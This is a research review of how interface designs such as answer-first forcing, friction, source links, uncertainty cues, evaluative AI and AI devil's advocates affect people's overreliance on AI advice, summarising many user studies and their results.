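In an experiment by Green and Chen that Agudo and colleagues describe, people estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then estimated again. Buçinca's forcing designs, one of which had people answer first, also helped when taken together.

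The results may differ partly because the two AIs gave people different amounts of information to check. Agudo's AI gave only a verdict, while Buçinca's listed the ingredients it had recognised, so someone who had already picked out the rice could see that rice was missing from the list. Answering first may help most when people can spot the AI's error by comparing their own answer with its explanation.

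### Partial explanations and delays

Research on partial explanations also supports making people think first. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and colleagues had 264 people look for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correct spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received an AI suggestion with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

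People did best with the full explanation, which suggests that either the gaps in the partial version didn't make them think or a lack of thinking wasn't their problem. In both tasks, a person can check an answer against an explanation fairly easily, which may be why a full explanation did better here than in earlier work. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), de Jong adds that participants engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason independently and relied on the AI's suggestion when they did not. This is a serious limit because people most need protection from wrong advice on questions they can't answer themselves.

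Delaying the AI's reply takes even less effort from the user, and may be less effective. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people wrote or gave advice with the help of a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start each reply. The length of the delay did not significantly affect how many prompts people sent or how often they copied and pasted the output. But people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the replies as more thoughtful than those who waited 2 seconds did, although the same model wrote them all.

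Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan the next question. Tan and colleagues planted no errors, so they couldn't test whether the delay changed overreliance, but a pause that makes an answer seem more considered could easily increase it.

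During the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, participants had a picture and a definite question in front of them, so they could work out an answer. Someone who has asked a chatbot to draft an article has much less to do until the draft appears, and this difference may matter.

### Friction in chatbots and writing tools

Open-ended writing usually has no single right answer to commit to, so designers have had to find other ways to keep users involved. For *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six chatbots that add friction to every exchange. Twenty-four people each wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each chatbot, another with ordinary ChatGPT, and another alone.

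Two of the chatbots required users to contribute. One accepted only prompts of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many words as the user had written. The other, User Echo, made users draft a tentative response before it replied. Two more restricted access to the reply. One blurred it unless the user held down four keys at once, and the other hid it again after 15 seconds. The last two changed the reply itself, one to a single sentence and the other to only questions.

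All six increased workload and gave people a stronger sense that the writing was their own. All six were also slower on average than writing without AI. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with ChatGPT and roughly twice that with the 20-word minimum.

After solving arithmetic problems, participants tried to recall what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.38 for the ChatGPT paragraph and 0.88 for the one they had written alone. Five of the six frictions improved recall significantly. The exception was User Echo, the closest of the six to the answer-first design. Chen and Gero suggest that users who had supplied an initial idea could still adopt the finished prose they got back. Similarly, starting independently did not keep Agudo's participants independent once they saw the AI's answer.

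The chatbot that replied in single sentences and the one that only asked questions also helped people recognise their own exact wording later. Neither produced a paragraph that users could paste in. Designers may do better to have users work on assembling an answer than on getting access to it, which can be wasted effort. Several participants said that the blurred and timed replies left them managing the interface when they wanted to develop their ideas. However, memory for one's own text is only an indirect sign of deliberation, and Chen and Gero did not test whether anyone caught a wrong answer.

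Welzel and Vincent (2026) found a related pattern in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, a study of 47 people who wrote about a short story. Writers who saw a complete AI answer to an analytical question moved measurably towards its vocabulary, sentence structure and sentiment, while those who saw only an outline for a creative task moved reliably towards its sentiment alone. Because the task and the kind of help both changed, the difference can't be attributed entirely to the outline.

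Welzel and Vincent tried to prompt reflection without interrupting the writer. They built an editor with a sidebar that shows, as people type, how closely their draft resembles the AI text they have consulted. Of the four students who tried it, one worked to reduce the resemblance, while another decided from the same display that there was room to rely on the AI more.

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, showed people a chart of an AI's supposed values on matters such as religion and trust before they wrote essays with its help. Among 149 participants in India and the United States, seeing the chart cut the AI-written share of the final essays by an average of 20%. Since most of the AI's suggestions had nothing to do with those values, writers may have become warier of the AI in general. By the definition of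 appropriate reliance, relying less on the AI is an improvement only if the suggestions they rejected were bad.

### When users dislike friction

One objection is that people will avoid or disable anything that slows them down. One of Chen and Gero's participants complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words." Another met the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and a third pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts. Bainbridge's operators similarly wrote numbers in their logs without noticing what they were, so requiring an action doesn't ensure that people do the thinking it is meant to prompt.

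How much users dislike a design is a poor guide to whether it works. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that a question about an AI plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't add to mental load, but users found a different question more helpful. User Echo added much less frustration than the 20-word minimum, although both involved a contribution from the user. Friction can therefore work without being annoying, and a company that chooses a design by user ratings could pick a less effective one.

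Buçinca and colleagues propose an adaptive system that uses forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially, taking account of the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition. This would remove most of the annoyance. But the system would have to predict where its advice might be wrong, so it would tend to skip forcing when the AI is confident but wrong.

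Another answer is to let users choose. Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to switch between probing questions and direct help, or to turn particular frictions on and off. OpenAI has offered a similar choice since July 2025 with ChatGPT's Study Mode, which takes users through a problem step by step. Students who want to learn have a reason to leave it on, but employees with a deadline have a reason to turn it off. The pathology study suggests that AI advice influences people most when they are under time pressure.

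The objection is even stronger in a workplace, where the user may not be the one who decides. De Jong points out that employers often buy AI to make decisions faster, and that a rival tool without the friction will look like better value. Experienced professionals who can already assess advice may find a system that withholds it tedious. Exempting them would require the system or the employer to judge who is competent, and professionals may resent that too.

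De Jong also expects repeated prompts to lose their effect through habituation, as security warnings do. Forcing functions may resist this better than approval prompts, because an answer takes more effort than a keypress, but the participant who typed repeated letters got around the requirement within one session. Most of the experiments on forcing lasted a single session, about 15 minutes in the meal study, so they can't show whether people who have to answer first are still thinking about their answers by the end of a week.

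## The case for making answers easier to check

Designers who hold this view think people skip checks because checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. They want to lower the verification cost, which is the time and effort needed to find out whether an AI output is correct. Forcing functions usually make an answer slower to accept without making it easier to check. If checking is quick and easy enough, people should do it without being forced to.

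The underlying rule is a comparison of expected costs and benefits. A check is worthwhile when:

*chance that the answer is wrong × loss the check would avoid > cost of checking*

Suppose a travel agent asks a chatbot whether a client needs a visa. The chatbot gets one such question in 20 wrong, and each wrong answer costs the agency $100 in rebooking. An unchecked answer therefore costs the agency $5 on average. Looking up the rule takes the agent 12 minutes, which costs $6 at $30 an hour, so skipping the check saves a dollar on average. If the chatbot links to the exact rule and checking takes two minutes, the check costs only $1 and avoids the $5 loss. Even if the quick check caught only half of the errors, it would still save $2.50 on average, more than it costs.

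Higher stakes have the same effect. If a wrong answer cost $1,000, the check would be worth far more than the 12 minutes it takes. But the agent has to guess how often the chatbot is wrong, and a fluent answer can make errors seem rarer than they are. The agent may also skip a worthwhile check if the client pays for the rebooking.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software teams, states the aim as "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance." Checking an answer can't take less effort than accepting it, which takes one keypress, so the rule makes sense only if "cheaper" also accounts for the harm from errors that get through. Reviewers who never see that harm have little reason to consider it.

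### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) sets out this account and tests it in five studies with 731 people. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to find the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and this path went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

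The first study used grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. On the smallest mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance, since solving the maze took little more effort than checking the path. On the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a reduction on the medium ones but didn't find one.

In the second study, some people received the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The list gave the same route as the highlighted path but was harder to follow. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the list than with the highlighted path, and the list worked no better than having no explanation.

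Another study used the largest mazes and paid 114 people one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. Shaw and Nave had combined pay with feedback, but these participants received no feedback during the paid mazes, so pay alone can reduce overreliance.

The researchers also measured how much an explanation was worth to people. In each round, 76 participants chose between higher pay with only the AI's suggestion and lower pay with both the suggestion and an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice. Out of 100 credits, participants gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

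In a small exploratory study, 15 people saw the part of the suggested path beyond the wall in blue, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. This result is of limited use to designers, because a system that can detect where its path crosses a wall could discard the answer before anyone sees it. It is harder to help people spot errors that the system can't detect.

A cost-benefit account can explain almost any result after the fact, because nobody observes mental effort directly. Vasconcelos and colleagues guarded against this by registering their main predictions in advance, and nine of the eleven held. But the mazes were low-stakes puzzles that some participants enjoyed, and every wrong answer came with an explanation containing a visible error.

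The behavior of the students in Skitka's simulated cockpit is harder to explain on this account, because they usually followed the computer's wrong instructions even though checking took only a glance. One reply is that even a glance takes effort for someone busy with another task. If so, the effort of checking depends partly on what else the person is doing, which the designer of an AI system may not control.

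### Why earlier explanations failed

The maze results suggest that explanations often disappointed researchers because they saved people too little work. The best-known example is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020). About 100 people in each condition judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that people and the AI could correct some of each other's mistakes.

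Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words (for the reviews) or a short argument (for the LSAT questions). On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People with the recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Adding explanations brought no significant improvement on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's top choice helped people when the AI was right but hurt them when it was wrong.

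Reading and judging a review took around 17 seconds, so highlighted words could save little time. They could also mislead a reader who stopped at a favourable opening sentence and missed the complaint at the end. Answering an LSAT question took about a minute, which left more time to save, but a short argument for one option is hard to assess without working through the question. The researchers had written an argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Among people who described using the explanations, 17% of those judging reviews used them to check the AI's reasoning, compared with 2% of those answering LSAT questions.

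Fok and Weld (2023) conclude from such results, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to solutions of certain mathematical problems, which are hard to find but quick to check. For example, a valid path through a maze proves that the maze has a way out. Most explanations in this research instead list the factors that influenced the AI. A judge may learn that a prediction of reoffending rested mainly on age and earlier arrests, but can't tell from that whether this defendant will reoffend.

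Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the recommendations and confidence scores were enough to produce that result without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known.

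### Sources and the people who open them

A language model's explanation is usually an argument for its answer, like the LSAT explanations. A link to a source should be more useful, because the reader can compare the answer with something the model didn't write. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions that most people can't answer from memory, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot answered half of the questions correctly.

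| What people saw | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. They also made people less curious. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer alone, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it added an explanation. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

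The best format depends on how reliable the chatbot is. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% of questions right with both explanations and sources, compared with 72% with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. They would catch the most wrong answers with sources alone, but would still miss two-thirds of them.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% of those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the people who chose to look and those who didn't. People who opened a source spent about two minutes on the question, twice as long as the others. Since everyone received the same flat payment whatever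 they answered, it is surprising that so many people took the extra time.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests that the links may have helped mainly by looking credible. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but it doesn't easily explain why they rejected more wrong ones.

People open even fewer sources in everyday searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary shown with search results, led to a click on a source the summary cited. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, ChatGPT had the highest click rate on references, about 12%, but users were still highly satisfied. Many of the answers may not have been worth checking.

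More worryingly, links can reassure people who don't open them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports a large experiment in which citations increased trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. Citations therefore make answers easier to check but can also make checking seem less necessary.

Linking claims more precisely to their evidence may help. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that connected a chatbot's claims about a dataset to the steps and results behind them. People tended to rate wrong claims as less accurate with these citations than with program code or no explanation, and correct claims as more accurate than with no explanation. Both are improvements, but in people's ratings rather than their decisions.

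Making answers easier to check may also do little where nobody else checks them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) uses a computer simulation of people who are influenced by what others do. Making checking easier did not by itself reduce the harm from overreliance, but making other people's checks visible did. The simulation isn't based on workplace data, so it can't show how strong this influence is in a real office.

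### Showing where an answer might be wrong

Designers can also try to direct checking to the answers most likely to need it. Some errors leave visible signs. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. Spotting the contradiction took only rough arithmetic, yet most people missed or ignored it. Software that pointed out contradictions might help more, but most of the wrong explanations contained none.

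Another approach is to highlight the words the model was least certain about. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this with 400 people, who answered LSAT questions, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the uncertain words in red or pink, while another saw ordinary advice followed by a reminder to verify it.

| LSAT advice | Kept their own answer when the advice was wrong | Switched when the advice was right |
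|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 44% | 66% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 71% |

Both columns cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. Highlighting made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. They also seemed to follow right advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. Highlighting would produce this pattern if it made people more suspicious of advice in general. Neither design significantly changed overall accuracy.

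One problem is that the colours mark words to which the model gave a low probability as it wrote. A word can have a low probability only because a synonym would fit as well, as with "large" and "big", and a false date can have a high one. People may also rely on the display instead of making the check it is meant to prompt. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more, and marking it at the level of relations led them to open fewer links and do fewer web searches.

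Confidence scores seem more promising when they match the AI's real error rate. Bansal and colleagues adjusted the scores in their review tasks this way, and some participants made a rule of accepting advice only above a threshold such as 85%. But people who follow this rule would still accept wrong advice when the AI is confident.

A chatbot can also express doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure, but". *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that doubt expressed in the first person can reduce overreliance when people are looking up information. This helps only if the chatbot expresses doubt when its answer is more likely to be wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% and stayed near the maximum regardless of the quality of their explanations.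 Those models are now old, but any chatbot that always expresses the same degree of confidence gives people no help in deciding when to check its answers.

### Warnings and withheld answers

The simplest warning is a standing notice that AI makes mistakes. In the LSAT experiment, the reminder to verify was the only design that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. It did not significantly improve that balance when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Each participant in the LSAT experiment saw the reminder on only four questions, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that its effect might not last.

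A general warning can also lower trust without helping people decide when to check. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports a 500-person experiment on using language models for health information. Information about the risks reduced participants' trust in the models but did not make them more confident in deciding when to rely on one. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), survey respondents disliked vague notices and preferred concrete advice such as "double-check for accuracy", though this preference is weak evidence that they would act on the advice.

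People respond to errors they can see. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) had participants bid to use an AI tool. The average bid was 27 cents after the tool made one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people can adjust their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds if they learn the right answer each time. Outside the laboratory, though, someone who follows financial or career advice may wait years to find out whether it was good.

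A designer could make up for some of that missing experience by telling users what kinds of questions the AI tends to get wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, includes an experiment in which such descriptions helped people detect errors. This fits the cost-benefit account, because the travel agent could then check the risky visa questions and skip the rest. But someone has to find the pattern of errors first, and it may change whenever the company updates the model.

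The system can also abstain, or decline to answer, when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot would get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and it declines 10, six of which it would have got wrong. Four of its 90 remaining answers are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 4%. Each check is now less than half as likely to find an error, so a sensible user will check less often. The remaining errors are in answers the system did not rate as likely to be wrong.

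Wolczynski and colleagues gave participants a series of personal finance decisions. Some participants received AI advice on every decision, while others had an AI that sometimes abstained. Abstention made self-described experts more willing to accept the advice they did get, apparently because they had less of it to weigh against their own judgment, but tended to make other people less willing. The researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain, and all of its advice was appropriate. The experiment therefore provides evidence about underreliance among confident users, but not about whether abstention helps people catch wrong answers.

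### Tasks with no quick check

Fok and Weld argue that most decisions can't easily be verified, whatever explanation the AI gives. In these cases, adding material can make an answer look better supported without making it easier to test. *VArify* (2026) cites research in which even specialists trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that showing an agent's steps can have a similar effect.

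Answers are especially hard to check for omissions. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. They could ask for an AI-written plan, from which the researchers had removed a key step. Participants saw a notice that AI can make mistakes, and the most complete plan for each event earned $10. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but often missed key information.

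The people who asked for help were less confident planners to begin with, so some might have missed the step anyway. A second experiment, with 300 people, assigned the advice at random, and those who received it became more confident in themselves and in the AI. A source link would not have helped these planners notice the missing step, because there was nothing to link to. They could have found it only by thinking through the event themselves, which they had asked the AI to do.

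## The case for an AI that questions instead of answering

Designers who hold this view think any recommendation, however well explained, encourages people to accept it. They want the AI to supply questions, objections or evidence and leave the conclusion to the user. For example, when someone wants help planning a camping trip, this kind of assistant might ask how the group will cook in the rain, while an ordinary one might confidently give a list that leaves out the stove.

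An AI that questions instead of answering goes further than most forcing functions, because it may never give an answer. Tutoring modes for students work in a similar way, but most proposals for this kind of AI are for people whose main aim is to make a good decision.

### Evidence without a verdict

The computer scientist Tim Miller made the best-known case for an AI that questions instead of answering in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, which describes two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to choose and then defends that advice, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never tells you what to choose. When Miller polled the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but most AI decision tools work like Bluster.

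Miller's alternative is evaluative AI, in which the user proposes a hypothesis and the system gives evidence for and against it. Suppose a dermatologist is examining a mark on a patient's back that could be any of seven conditions, including the skin cancers melanoma and basal cell carcinoma.

| Step | Recommend and explain | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing down | The system picks basal cell carcinoma | The system drops the unlikely conditions and leaves three |
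| Starting point | The doctor reads the system's diagnosis | The doctor chooses which of the three to test first |
| Evidence | The system shows what supports its diagnosis | For carcinoma, the system shows support (the mark's colour, scarring and bleeding) and counter-evidence (its uneven shape, itching and a recent change of colour) |
| If the doctor has doubts | The system can explain why it rejected melanoma | The system gives the evidence for and against melanoma too |
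| Decision | The doctor accepts or rejects the diagnosis | The doctor chooses a diagnosis |

Counter-evidence is central to Miller's argument. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about all the possible diagnoses did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI therefore uses an expert's first hunch, which many forcing functions are designed to interrupt.

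A system can measure each piece of evidence by comparing how common a feature is when the hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false:

*weight of evidence = log (chance of the feature if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the feature if it is false)*

Suppose that 60% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 20% of the other conditions. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm gives a weight of about +1.1, so bleeding supports the diagnosis. If 10% of the carcinomas itch, compared with 40% of the other conditions, the ratio is 0.25 and the weight is about −1.4. The two weights add up to about −0.3, which is slight evidence against carcinoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that applies this method to images of skin lesions.

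The method has two weaknesses. Adding the weights assumes that the features are independent, so if bleeding and scarring usually occur together, the system counts much of the same evidence twice. The weights also adjust only the starting odds, so a very rare condition can remain unlikely even when every feature supports it. A doctor who sees only the weights could forget that.

### Testing evidence against recommendations

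*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this method with 302 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, using features such as the house's age and location. One group saw the AI's prediction and the weights behind it. The other two groups saw no prediction: one saw the same weights as the first group, and the other saw the weights for all three price ranges. The AI predicted the wrong price range for half of the houses.

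| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Chose a different answer when the AI was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Hiding the prediction seems to account for the whole fall in overreliance, since the two groups that didn't see it overrelied about equally. But people who saw evidence for only one unnamed price often couldn't tell what it supported, and they missed many of the AI's right answers. People who saw evidence for all three prices avoided most of those misses, had the best-calibrated confidence, and took no longer than the others.

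These results are encouraging, but people still reached the AI's wrong answer more than half the time without ever seeing it. Some would have reached it on their own, though the experiment can't show how many because Le and colleagues had no group without AI. One of the developers of evaluative AI also helped run the test, which makes independent results more valuable.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared five designs, including no AI, a plain recommendation, and evidence without a recommendation. In the study, 290 people in Britain judged whether a theme was present in a text. The researchers measured how well people could detect the theme and, separately, how readily they said it was present. They found similar performance but a hidden bias, meaning a tendency to lean towards "yes" or "no" that accuracy alone can conceal. For example, if a new display made doctors readier to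 diagnose cancer, they might miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms, while getting the same number of cases right.

### Questions can steer too

Designers can also turn the AI's explanation into a question. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives an example from an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An AI presents the claim that violent video games cause aggression, based on one player who stabbed another after losing a game. In the question version, the AI asks whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays such games will be aggressive.

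In the experiment, reported in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 210 people judged whether statements were logically valid. Some saw questions from the AI, some saw a recommendation with an ordinary explanation, and some got no feedback. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people who saw the questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups. They were also keener to check the information against other sources. By contrast, the chatbot explanations in the previous section made people less curious.

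The question about video games is leading, since anyone who reads it can guess that the answer is no. The system also has to identify the fallacy before it can ask about it. If it sees a fallacy where there is none, it could ask an equally leading question and make people doubt a sound argument. They might be especially slow to suspect the question, because they would feel that they had reached the conclusion themselves. A fair test would include misguided questions about valid statements and count how many people reject those statements.

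Evidence can steer people in the same way. For one house in Le's study, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the right answer was high. Miller's shortlist carries a similar risk, because if the system wrongly drops melanoma, the dermatologist may never ask about it. Even without a verdict, the user still depends on which evidence and options the system selects.

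### The AI as critic

An AI's answer can be free of errors and still leave the user with a hard question. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) describes a user who asked the Bing chatbot how we should evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. The chatbot described the general consensus that Jefferson was a complex figure who championed democracy and owned hundreds of slaves. Making this answer easier to check would do little for the user, because the facts are right and the hard part is deciding what to make of them. A historian would ask who constructed this account, from what sources, and how other accounts differ.

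Sarkar argues that AI should act as a "provocateur". Instead of writing a report, it would point out weak arguments and the writer's assumptions, and perhaps question whether the report is worth writing. Sarkar admits that constant criticism would frustrate people and suggests other forms of challenge, such as a map of the evidence for and against a claim. Much office work also lacks an agreed standard of good reasoning for the AI to apply, and few people are taught to question a slide deck the way historians are taught to question a source.

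Microsoft researchers have built prototypes based on this idea. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) presents one that places critiques inside an AI workflow, and argues that people's deference to AI is a greater danger than AI's factual errors. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested such critiques, called "provocations", with 24 spreadsheet users. Each person used an AI tool to draw up a shortlist, either of charities applying for grants or of films for a family evening. The tool suggested criteria, and for half the participants it added a critique of up to two sentences to each criterion. For example, it suggested favouring charities with specific proposals, and added the critique that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success.

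The researchers tested whether the critiques would stop people from converging on the same AI-approved list. They scored the overlap between lists from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). For charity lists, the median overlap was 0.30 with critiques and 0.47 without. For film lists, it was 0.55 with critiques and 0.77 without. Both differences were in the direction the researchers hoped for, but neither was statistically significant, and only six people made each kind of list under each condition. The critiques also had no significant effect on overall questionnaire scores for reflective thinking or trust.

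The better evidence comes from what people said as they worked and in interviews afterwards. Drosos and colleagues found signs that the critiques led people to question both the AI's criteria and their own thinking. The effect depended on how urgent and important the task was, and on whether the critique suggested something the person could do. But everyone in the study had to think aloud, which few people do in ordinary work and which may itself encourage reflection. More varied lists are also not necessarily better.

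More criticism isn't necessarily better either. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found that combining two kinds of question about an AI's plan may be ineffective or even harmful. The AI's questions may also replace the user's own. De Jong points out that a professional who reflects only when the system prompts them to may not be learning to reflect unprompted.

### Devil's advocates in groups

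Committees sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing opinion. People in this role often don't believe what they are saying, which weakens their arguments. They may also worry about annoying their colleagues, whereas an AI has no standing in the group to lose.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 350 people in 120 groups, mostly of three. Participants read the profile of a real defendant and predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years. They then saw a prediction from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat window and voted. In some groups a language model argued against RiskComp, and in others against the majority's first opinion. It either posted three short critiques at the start or replied to members throughout the discussion.

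Only the version that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy compared with groups that had no devil's advocate, and the gain was small. With four versions tested and a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold for significance, the gain could be due to chance. No version significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong predictions.

The improvement also came mainly outside the cases where groups most needed a critic. Those cases involved Black defendants with few previous offences, for whom RiskComp's predictions were worst because the researchers had left them out of its training data. The devil's advocate had RiskComp's predictions but no information about this gap. It also ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and sometimes repeated itself until people ignored it. Newer models should argue better, but they would still need information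 about where the other system is weak.

The groups that made the most accurate decisions rated their own performance lowest. They also found their teammates' contributions less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the constant argument caused discomfort.

A group may also hear an objection without intending to act on it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" with a different preference. When an AI raised counterarguments, juniors' average rating of the experience rose from 3.79 to 4.92 out of 7. Yet across the experiment, final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

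In another version, the junior could send the AI a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. The researchers expected this to make juniors feel safer, but their average score for psychological safety fell from 4.25 to 3.17. Juniors saw their colleagues dismiss the arguments, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." An AI critic can save a person from having to object, but the objection may then carry less weight. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the seniors should have listened.

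### When people want an answer

Miller's audience overwhelmingly preferred Prudence, but they had no actual decision to make. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a participant who had worked with an AI devil's advocate thought that if the outcome would be the same, "it's better to use less energy." *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also acknowledges that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation to the effort of weighing evidence. Miller would reserve evaluative AI for infrequent, medium- or high-stakes decisions where an accountable person has time to explore the options.

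Even a user who enjoys weighing evidence loses something when the system withholds a correct answer. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this loss with 140 people who sorted short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Everyone answered first, then received help from an AI and answered again. The AI either recommended a category, gave evidence for and against each one, or argued against whatever the person had chosen. It was right 90% of the time for some participants and 65% for others, and the researchers told each participant which rate applied. People working alone in pilot tests were right about 80% of the time.

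With the 90% AI, people were significantly more accurate when it simply recommended a category. With the 65% AI, people who saw evidence for and against each category tended to do best, but their lead was significant only over those with the devil's advocate. The devil's advocate attacked every first answer, including those that matched the AI's own prediction, so it gave people no clue about which objections to take seriously.

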